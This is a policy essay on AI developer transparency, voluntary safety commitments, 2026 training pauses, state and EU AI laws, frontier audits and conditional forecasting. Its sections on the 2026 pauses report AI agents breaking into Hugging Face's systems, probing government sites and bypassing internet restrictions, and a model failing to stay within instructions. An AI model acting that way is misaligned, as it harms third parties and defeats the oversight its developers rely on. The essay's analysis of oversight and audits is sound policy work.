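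This was a new model, so AI21 Labs may have had worse data about it. Energy and emissions depend partly on suppliers, and the company's earlier estimate of emissions ranged from 2 to 300 tonnes. But a developer can estimate how much computation it used from its own records. The 2025 rules also generally gave a point to a company that said it lacked a figure and named the firm that had it. AI21 Labs could apparently have earned points this way, but it earned none for energy or emissions.

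OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025, though it knows whose computers it uses. A contract could have prevented it from naming the supplier, but the scoring rules usually gave a point for explaining such a restriction.

OpenAI scored zero on all the computing indicators in 2025. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it had trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The figure is rough, but it suggests that the company can disclose information about its hardware when doing so makes a product look impressive.

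### Do the scores reflect priorities?

Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency, rather than industry-wide pressures. They point out that IBM met all 34 indicators about how its model was made, while Midjourney and the French company Mistral met none. This difference shows that the state of the industry did not make disclosure either impossible or unavoidable.

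That argument rules out two extremes, but companies in the same industry can face different pressures. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know what a model contains before they rely on it, while customers of a consumer chatbot seldom ask. Developers also face different legal risks, because a company that lists its training data may help authors sue it. Wan and colleagues also mention these incentives.

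Shared incentives also seem to explain the middle of the ranking better than separate priorities do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, came fourth to eighth out of 13. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

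Priorities and incentives are both forms of motivation, so whichever explains the scores, the evidence still suggests that capability was not the main obstacle. The distinction affects what would change the scores. If a company is secretive because its managers don't value openness, new managers might publish more, but if publishing would drive away customers or lead to lawsuits, new managers would probably make the same choice until those consequences changed.

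The companies' explanations for withholding information concern both the harm from publishing it and their ability to produce it. For 27 indicators, Anthropic says that the information is proprietary and that it withholds it to protect its competitive position. Google gave more specific reasons, and most of them also concern harm from publishing, such as the loss of trade secrets. But it also said that the industry has no standard way to measure environmental impact, which is a claim about ability. IBM and Writer published energy and water figures without waiting for a standard. Google could publish its figures and explain what is wrong with them, an option also open to the North Carolina hospital that complained about risk adjustment.

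One company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms that serve businesses. This is a weak excuse, since the three most transparent developers all serve businesses.

### Can frontier developers do what IBM did?

IBM's score of 95 shows that one company can publish nearly everything on the list at once, which the 82 precedents of 2023 did not show. But IBM is not a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability. Astra is a different class of project from the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite model, which IBM told the researchers had cost about $10 million in total, including $2 million for the final round of basic training.

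As with the two hospitals, the comparison should concern what IBM's success depended on, and that varies from item to item.

A frontier developer knows its own costs, suppliers and organisation chart at least as well as IBM knows its own, and it has plenty of staff who could write a report. For items like these, IBM's record is strong evidence that a frontier developer would succeed if it tried.

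*Training data* is harder to judge. Only IBM disclosed its sources of licensed data. Frontier developers presumably know who they have paid, but they may have more to lose in court than IBM does. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. Legal risk would explain a refusal to publish the sources, but publishing them would still be feasible unless a licence forbids it.

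Some of IBM's points may not be precedents for disclosure. IBM said that it lacks information about how its customers use its models, and a company could earn points under the scoring rules for saying so. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so it can count its users and their requests. It is better placed than IBM to publish such figures, but IBM's score doesn't show that anyone has published them.

The same indicator can also cover different actions. A developer earns a point for releasing its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run it. This is fairly harmless for a small business model, but releasing a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws would permanently give everyone that ability. Both releases are technically easy, but a legislature would be wrong to cite IBM as proof that frontier developers can release their weights safely.

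### Promises to the White House

The Index measures what companies publish, whether or not they promised to. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies kept their promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies accepted eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and research. The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every case independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed the cases on which they disagreed.

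The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company could therefore keep a promise and still score zero. This matters most for protecting model weights from theft, the commitment with the lowest average score. That average was 17% or 23%, depending on which of the paper's two conflicting scores for Palantir is used, 0% or 100%. Wan and colleagues later found that eight of their 13 developers described such protections, partly because the Index had prompted new disclosures. Some of the companies that scored zero earlier probably had protections they had not disclosed.

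High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but some got a full score because they made no models that produce either. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

Individual indicators are more informative about capability and motivation. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. None met the indicator on supporting efforts to help the public understand AI, although companies this large could easily pay for a few courses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Such agreements also require a willing agency, so the other 14 companies' failure to meet this indicator is weaker evidence of reluctance.

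The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. A company that tested its models in 2024 may have planned to do so anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they changed.

The safety policies that companies write for themselves are even harder to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these policies on 65 criteria and found that vague wording often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Many of the policies stem from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), 20 companies promised to publish a policy, and eight had not done so. The 20 companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit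 they had set.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had made a similar promise in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

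*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that companies revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally and that competition weakens those commitments. Anthropic's policy change fits this argument. The change is evidence about what Anthropic expected to be willing to do, but changing a policy doesn't make a company less able to stop training. Within months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their work.

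### What the developers paused in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then found early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability defined in its safety policy. It described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and, two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

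Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's pause followed two incidents it had reported in late July. Anthropic gave its own account on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Developer | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The July break-in | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | Some resumed fairly quickly, others only after changes |
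| OpenAI | The break-in and the signs about Astra | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its own two incidents | Outside cyber tests and some higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | A further incident in September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | No fixed end |

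Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards it for doing well.

OpenAI had paused access to another model earlier in the summer. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a few people inside the company were using the model, which was built for very long tasks, when it failed in ways the usual tests had missed.

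None of the August pauses stopped all of OpenAI's work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company continued smaller training runs and kept working on its products. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI slowed Astra on 7 August, it said it would still release the model eventually. It released Astra on 3 September, and two days earlier it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

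Public statements were a poor guide to what Anthropic was doing. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said on 14 August that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training. The statements may be consistent, since they could refer to different models and different work. But anyone relying on the February policy and the 14 August statement would probably have predicted no pause.

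The September pause was broader. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) ties it to incidents over the summer and reports OpenAI's statement that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to a training run on 20 September. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its instructions in tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

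Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that his company had delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Delaying a launch is a smaller step than halting training, because the company can keep improving the model in the meantime.

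### How much a pause of a few weeks shows

The August pauses show that a leading developer can stop important training despite competition. OpenAI stopped, strengthened its security and started again, with no public sign that a government had ordered it to. Its success didn't depend on luck, because a company can stop its own computers whenever it decides to.

The short pauses are much weaker evidence about longer ones. If a developer is six weeks ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for two weeks while the rival continues, it is still four weeks ahead. If it pauses for six months, it ends up about 20 weeks behind. A company could be quite willing to bear the financial cost of the first pause but refuse the second because it may lose its position. Anthropic's revised policy makes nearly the same distinction, since a pause under it depends on having a lead.

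The known costs in August were modest for a company of OpenAI's size. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitored. It also said that the security work had delayed its research. A six-month halt would also leave chips idle, staff restless and investors disappointed, and the August record doesn't show how OpenAI would cope with those problems.

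The pauses also followed embarrassing incidents, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. As with the hospital that published its death rates after a newspaper exposed it, we can infer that some combination of pressures was enough to bring about the change, but not that either company would have paused because of a worrying test result alone. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a test result can be enough, because the reported reason was the model's behaviour in internal tests. But OpenAI had just had another incident, so the two motives are hard to separate.

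In August, OpenAI also expected to solve the problem. It knew roughly which security measures it lacked, and it restarted its largest run once it judged they were in place. Staying paused would be harder for a developer that could find no adequate safeguard and had a rival about to overtake it. The Seoul promise was meant for that situation, and nothing in August tested the promise. The September pause could become the first real test if the safeguards take months, but in early October it was only a couple of weeks old.

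It is also unclear whether any of these pauses took place while rivals continued at their usual pace. OpenAI acted without a formal agreement, but Anthropic stopped some of its own training in the same summer, so a leading rival may also have been moving more slowly for part of the time. The pauses therefore don't show what either company would do if it were the only one to stop.

### Evaluators inside the companies

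On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that Amodei was right, without promising to do the same.

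There is good evidence that both companies could keep this promise. Wang and colleagues credited each of them with using outside testers, and their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute already let a government body examine their models directly. Permanent evaluators would see more than visiting ones, including unreleased models and perhaps internal disputes, so these precedents don't cover everything. The companies control most of the obstacles, such as access and confidentiality rules.

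It is much less certain that the companies will keep their pledges. In early October the pledges were less than four weeks old, too recent to judge whether they had been kept. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two best records on the White House commitments, which is mildly encouraging. But those scores came partly from promises that were easy to satisfy, and Anthropic had withdrawn a more demanding one seven months earlier. Outsiders could judge the new pledges fairly easily if the companies published who the evaluators were, what they could see, and whether they could report a problem without the company's permission.

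## How are forecasts made of what AI developers could do under different oversight?

Anthropic and OpenAI would invite evaluators to work inside their companies. A legislature that wants every frontier developer to admit an auditor has to estimate how many could do so, and the companies that volunteered are only part of the evidence. A forecaster first has to work out whether the law would change how much developers want to comply, what they are able to do, or what outsiders can find out.

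### What four kinds of oversight change

| Regime | Motivation | Capability | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Adds the embarrassment of breaking a promise | Little change | Outsiders learn what the developer chooses to tell them |
| Mandatory disclosure | Adds penalties for silence | Developers need staff and records to produce the reports | Outsiders learn the developer's plans and the incidents it reports |
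| Mandatory audit | Adds the risk of being found out | Developers need auditors and a safe way to show them secrets | An outsider checks some of the developer's claims |
| Licensing with a power to stop work | Makes permission depend on passing | Removes the lawful option of going ahead without approval | A regulator sees evidence before the work starts |

The US federal government still relied mainly on pledges in late 2026. At the end of September, AI executives met President Trump in Washington to endorse a policy that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

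New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is an example of mandatory disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may worry it more than the fine.

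A disclosure law can make a company report what it knows, but does less to make it notice a problem. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a company determines that an incident has happened, or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe. OpenAI might therefore have reported two months after the first signs and still met such a deadline. In the longer run, the duty to report gives companies a reason to hire people who would notice problems sooner.

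An audit makes it riskier for a developer to publish a safety plan and ignore it. An audit also depends on things the developer does not control, such as whether there are enough competent auditors.

Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get permission before they act. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described how a government could introduce it gradually. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a structured argument that each run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do, and eventually wait for approval. The government could enforce this by letting only compliant companies accumulate the most advanced chips. Belfield thought the extra burden would be small, because only a handful of companies train models at the frontier and they already assess risks when they plan a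 run. He also assumed that progress would keep depending on enormous amounts of computing, and said the proposal would be much less compelling if it did not.

Training without a licence might remain technically easy, so a forecaster has to say whether the law is one of the conditions held fixed.

### The laws in December 2026

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Closest regime |
|---|---|---|
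| EU AI Act | Duties for makers of general-purpose models apply, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 | Disclosure, with some powers to inspect and to block sales |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, registration already open | Disclosure |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Disclosure plus independent audits |

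None of the four is a full licensing regime. The European law comes closest, because it gives the Commission power over models sold in the EU. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers don't give the Commission authority over each training run in California.

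The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which model makers can sign to show how they comply with their duties. Those that don't sign must still meet the same duties in some other way.

There is little early evidence of compliance. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for the makers of models that pose "systemic risk", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. Some went to companies that had neither joined voluntary talks with the Office nor published the required summary of their training data.

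A company that has not published a summary may be unwilling to, or it may have kept poor records. How soon it publishes one after the letter could help to show which. If it publishes a detailed summary within a few weeks, it could probably have done so before. If it takes a year, the delay is some evidence of poor records, although its lawyers may also be stalling.

The Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. A Commission official said the Act does not apply during tests, but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had so far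 only asked for information, and had not found a violation or imposed a penalty.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers have until 1 January to register, and the number that do will be the first real compliance figure. Because registration is easy, even full registration would show very little about whether developers can do anything harder.

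California's law, which came into force a year before the other two state laws, is meant to produce evidence about AI risks, but it is less clear how much of that evidence anyone outside the companies will be able to check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and a dozen colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. It treats basic questions as open, including which companies the policy should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined the California and New York laws as they stood in January and found no independent verification mechanism in either. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, New York has since founded a research centre in Binghamton that will help the state review companies'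 frameworks, so the gap there may be narrowing.

### Easy laws are the ones that pass

Even if developers complied perfectly with all four of these laws, that would be weak evidence that they would comply with stricter rules, such as a licensing regime. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. Legislators therefore chose the rules partly because they were easy to obey.

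California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have been a harder test. It included mandatory audits, a ban on deploying some models, and a dedicated regulator, all of which SB 53 leaves out. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls what remained "disclosure of intentions".

The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics called this technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. On feasibility, they were mostly right about models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies, but mostly wrong about models that run only on their developer's computers. The final bill limited the duty to copies under the developer's control. OpenAI's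 and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 showed that a developer can stop some of its own work when it decides to.

Illinois made audits mandatory fairly soon after the California veto, so the veto did not mean that no state would require them. It is still unknown whether developers can pass the audits.

### Could every developer admit an auditor?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for what AI developers could do under different oversight. It defines four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

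| Level | What the auditor does | Rough cost | When the authors thought it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests one system for a few weeks or months and mostly trusts what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already, in January 2026 |
| 2 | Spends months checking claims against logs, internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
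| 3 | Monitors the company for years and can examine any part of it | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if large investments began soon |
| 4 | Monitors it continuously, with methods designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

The case for the first level rests on what AI developers have already done. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage work. British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. These are precedents only for the developers that took part, and participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few companies.

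For the higher levels, Brundage and colleagues rely much more on examples from other industries. Companies routinely show their accounts to financial auditors and pay outsiders to try to break into their computers. When two firms consider a merger, each may show its secrets to a "clean team", whose members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. These practices make it plausible that an AI developer could show an auditor its training records without losing its trade secrets. The closest AI example is a much smaller trial, in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tested software that lets each side keep its data hidden from the other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

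Brundage and colleagues also describe where the analogies fail. An AI system may change within days of an audit, whereas a company's accounts for last year stay the same. Developers also run many models at once, including internal versions with fewer safeguards, so an auditor can be right about the model she tested and still give a misleading impression of the company.

Oversight has also failed in older industries. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors while they committed fraud, and the American aviation regulator let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX. Financial auditing is therefore a good precedent for giving outsiders access to confidential information, but a weaker one for ensuring that they judge it correctly. Part of this problem may be fixable, as the experiment in Gujarat suggests, because auditors there became more accurate once the plants no longer chose or paid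 them.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from a mandate, as makers of catalytic converters gained from limits on car exhaust. This is a reason to check their estimates for the second level, but less of a reason to doubt their view that the third and fourth levels were not yet feasible, since an auditor has little to gain by saying an audit cannot be done.

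### From an evaluator to someone who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues think an auditor is not enough. They want someone outside the company who can stop a training run or a release, and they expect developers to reach that arrangement in three steps.

1. A developer publishes who can stop its work, who can override them, how long each new model took to build and how long independent checkers needed.
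2. It signs a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop certain actions, such as a training run above an agreed size.
3. A law makes the arrangement binding on everyone.

They argue that one developer could take the first step alone, within a week. This seems feasible, since the developer already knows who makes its decisions and the step reveals little about how its models work. If no outsider has reviewed a model yet, the developer can only report that. It is less clear whether any developer would want to publish the name of the person who overrode a warning.

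The second step relies partly on Anthropic's promise that its evaluators will have the same access as employees. That access would require a contract anyway, and Rosenbacke and colleagues say that only a clause giving the evaluators a veto is missing. But a company willing to grant access may still refuse to grant a veto, so the promise is weak evidence that Anthropic would agree to one.

Anthropic has compared its plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the plan leaves out the three features that make bank supervision work: the bank has no discretion over the supervisor's pay, the supervisor has a known series of increasingly severe measures, and the last of these is a power to act. They also use banking to show that oversight can begin by contract before a law requires it. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks belonged to a clearing house that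 inspected its members, published what it found and expelled those that failed.

The clearing house had a strong hold over its members because a bank that lost its membership would have found it harder to settle payments. AI developers don't belong to any group that they need as much. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly recognise this, warning that a developer facing a stop could leave the agreement or move the work abroad. They suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers make supervision a condition of doing business. They think a contract would bind only willing developers, and that durable oversight would need a law.

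Their broader evidence is a list of fifty older arrangements, from the football referee to the quarantine of ships, almost all of which they say began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. This shows that large institutions can start small, but not how often small starts grow, because they ranked the examples by familiarity and hardly anyone remembers a rule that only one guild adopted. The list does include failures, such as the collapse of Credit Suisse under a supervisor that never used its strongest power, but those arrangements were already established when they failed.

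Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that their analogies have limits. The older oversight arrangements were designed for slower activities, mostly within one country, and for harm that could usually be undone. Bank supervision stops at national borders. Once model weights are public, nobody can recall them the way a carmaker recalls cars. An AI system may also be able to read a safety checklist and plan around it.

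### A forecast with numbers

To see how such evidence is used to make a forecast, suppose that 30% of developers now try to admit an outside auditor and that 90% of those succeed. (All numbers in this example are illustrative.) As with the earlier safeguards, multiplying the two gives the share of developers that end up with an audit, 27%.

Now suppose that a law would raise the share that try to 95%. If the newcomers succeeded as often as the volunteers, the forecast would be:

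0.95 × 0.90 = 86%

But the 90% comes from developers that chose to try. The law adds another 65% of developers, and if only 60% of those succeed, the forecast is:

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.60 = 66%

The 20-point gap comes from a selection effect. A developer with good records and a large security team expects an audit to go well, so it is more likely to volunteer. One that has lost track of which models its staff are using expects an audit to go badly and avoids it until the law requires one. So the volunteers' success rate overstates what other developers could do.

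| Success rate among newcomers | Share of all developers with an audit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27% |
| 40% | 53% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 90% | 86% |
| 100% | 92% |

Selection can also work the other way. A very capable developer may refuse an audit because it has valuable secrets, while a weaker competitor volunteers to attract customers. Google withheld information mostly for reasons of this kind. If the developers that refused did so to protect secrets, the newcomers might do better than the volunteers. A forecaster who has to choose a row of the table should therefore find out why the other developers did not volunteer.

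The table also assumes that there are enough auditors. If there are 20 developers, 27% is about five audits, while a mandate would lead 19 developers to seek audits in the same year. If auditors could handle only ten, no more than 50% of developers could be audited, however capable the developers were. Brundage and colleagues list the supply of auditors among the most urgent problems and worry that rapid growth would reduce quality.

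The 95% is also a guess, and it depends on the penalty. If the law required a second-level audit costing $1 million or more, and fined companies as lightly as New York does, some developers would lose less by paying the first fine than by complying. Forecasters must also define what counts as an audit, because a developer that passes a three-week test of one model might fail a two-year examination of the whole company.

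Finally, the newcomers' success rate is unlikely to stay at 60%. The Lucas critique suggests that developers that expect an audit every year will start keeping the records that auditors want, so a forecast for the first year may be far too low for the fourth.

### "As fast as technically feasible"

Some AI forecasters deliberately set motivation aside. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has made forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. These are estimates of how soon developers could build a system if nobody chose to slow down.

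A forecast of what will happen has to include the chance that somebody does. Suppose, again for illustration, that a forecaster gives some capability a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 at full speed and a 20% chance if companies or governments deliberately slow the work. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that they slow it, her overall forecast is:

0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 38%

Neither figure is wrong, but only the 38% allows for a slowdown. Quoting the 50% as a prediction therefore assumes that no slowdown will happen, while quoting the 38% as a technical limit treats a possible slowdown as a technical constraint. *AI 2027* shows how much the difference can matter, as its scenario splits into two endings when the leading company decides whether to slow down.

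A forecast that assumes progress as fast as is "technically feasible" needs to specify who is developing the AI and with what resources, as any claim about feasibility does. A company with its present budget could go at one speed, and a government that took over the country's data centres might manage another. The pauses of 2026 also mean that progress was arguably slower than it could have been. If a capability arrives later than forecast, the forecaster can blame the pauses, and it is hard to know whether she is right.

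### A published forecast that depends on safeguards

Forecasts conditional on a specific AI law seem to be rare. One of the closest is *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

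| Condition | Median expert's yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI models match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| The same, with strong safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The same people estimate a probability under each condition, so differences between the answers don't come from differences between the people. By their estimates, the safeguards would remove most of the added risk. But the last row combines measures, one of which applies to firms that make DNA rather than to AI developers, so it can't show how much of the reduction would come from regulating AI alone.

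A forecast that depends on "strong safeguards" assumes that the safeguards work as described. It leaves out the chance that developers try to build them and fail, which is what a legislature considering a mandate would most like to know.

### A conditional probability is not an effect

A forecaster can think that serious harm from AI is more likely with an audit law than without one, yet not think that audits cause harm. Legislatures often act when they are frightened, and the danger that frightened them may persist after the law passes.

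Suppose that the next few years will be either calm or alarming, and that an audit law would reduce the chance of serious harm by a quarter in both cases:

| | Calm (70% likely) | Alarming (30% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of serious harm without the law | 4% | 20% |
| Chance of serious harm with the law | 3% | 15% |

The law makes everybody safer and lowers the overall chance of serious harm from 8.8% to 6.6%. Estimating this effect requires comparing the same circumstances with and without the law. Comparing the futures in which it passes with those in which it doesn't would wrongly suggest that it more than doubles the danger, from about 5% to about 12%, because most of the futures in which it passes are alarming ones.

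The bias can also make a law look better than it is. If legislatures tend to pass audit laws once most developers already admit auditors, audits will be common wherever the law exists, even though the law changed very little. The pattern CSIS found makes this a real concern.

A forecaster can reduce the problem by asking about a surprise, such as "How many developers would admit an auditor if a court unexpectedly upheld the law?" An unexpected ruling gives less information about the state of the world than the condition in "How many developers will admit an auditor if the law passes?" The question is still hard because people struggle to imagine a law without imagining the events that led to it.

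### Only one future can be scored

Forecasters usually learn from their mistakes by comparing their forecasts with the results. Suppose Anna and Ben both expect 27% of developers to have an audit next year if a proposed law fails. If it passes, Anna expects 86% and Ben expects 40%. The law fails and 27% of developers have an audit, so both were exactly right about that case, but nobody can find out whose forecast was better for the case where the law passes.

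Forecasters also have little reason to spend a week working out what would happen under a law that has a 5% chance of passing, because they will probably get no reward for the work. If legislators are listening, a forecaster may also be tempted to bias her forecast towards the policy she prefers, since a forecast that helps to defeat a law will never be tested.

The dates that Brundage and colleagues gave for the third and fourth levels of audit have the same weakness. They said the third might be ready by early 2027 if large investments began soon. If it isn't ready by then, either they were too optimistic or the money never came. Readers have to decide whether the condition was met before they can score the forecast, so Brundage and colleagues would have done better to name a sum.

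*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Yiling Chen and colleagues, 2011) showed that forecasters can have good reason to be honest about every option if the decision-maker gives each option some chance of being chosen and adjusts the forecasters' scores for those chances. Legislatures will not choose laws at random, but a regulator that cannot audit every developer in the first year could draw lots to decide which to audit first, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned plants at random. With perhaps ten or twenty developers, only a large effect would be detectable.

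Differences between jurisdictions can help in the same way. Illinois will require audits and New York will not, while California gives companies 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours. But the same few companies operate in all three states. A developer that builds a reporting system to meet New York's deadline will probably use it in California too, so California's results would improve without any change in its law. Comparing companies just above and just below the $500 million threshold may be more useful, although there may be very few of either.

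Staggered start dates are also a partial remedy. California's law took effect a year before New York's, so researchers can see whether developers changed their conduct in January 2026 or only as the New York deadline approached. But the New York and Illinois laws start together. If developers tighten their security in early 2027, it will be hard to tell whether New York's fines or Illinois's auditors were the reason. The effect of Illinois's audit requirement would have been easier to study if it had begun a few months later.

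Forecasters can also commit to intermediate predictions. In the audit example, they might predict how many developers will sign a contract with an auditor by June, how many auditors will be available, and how many first audits will fail because records are missing. A forecaster who expected 86% could then see within months that 95% of developers were trying but the newcomers were failing, and which of her assumptions had been wrong.

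Most of the experts in the biorisk survey did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists before 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that OpenAI's o3 model already had. This counts against their judgement of how fast AI improves. It is much weaker evidence about their risk estimates of 1.5% and 0.4%, because someone can misjudge when a danger will arrive and still estimate its size correctly.
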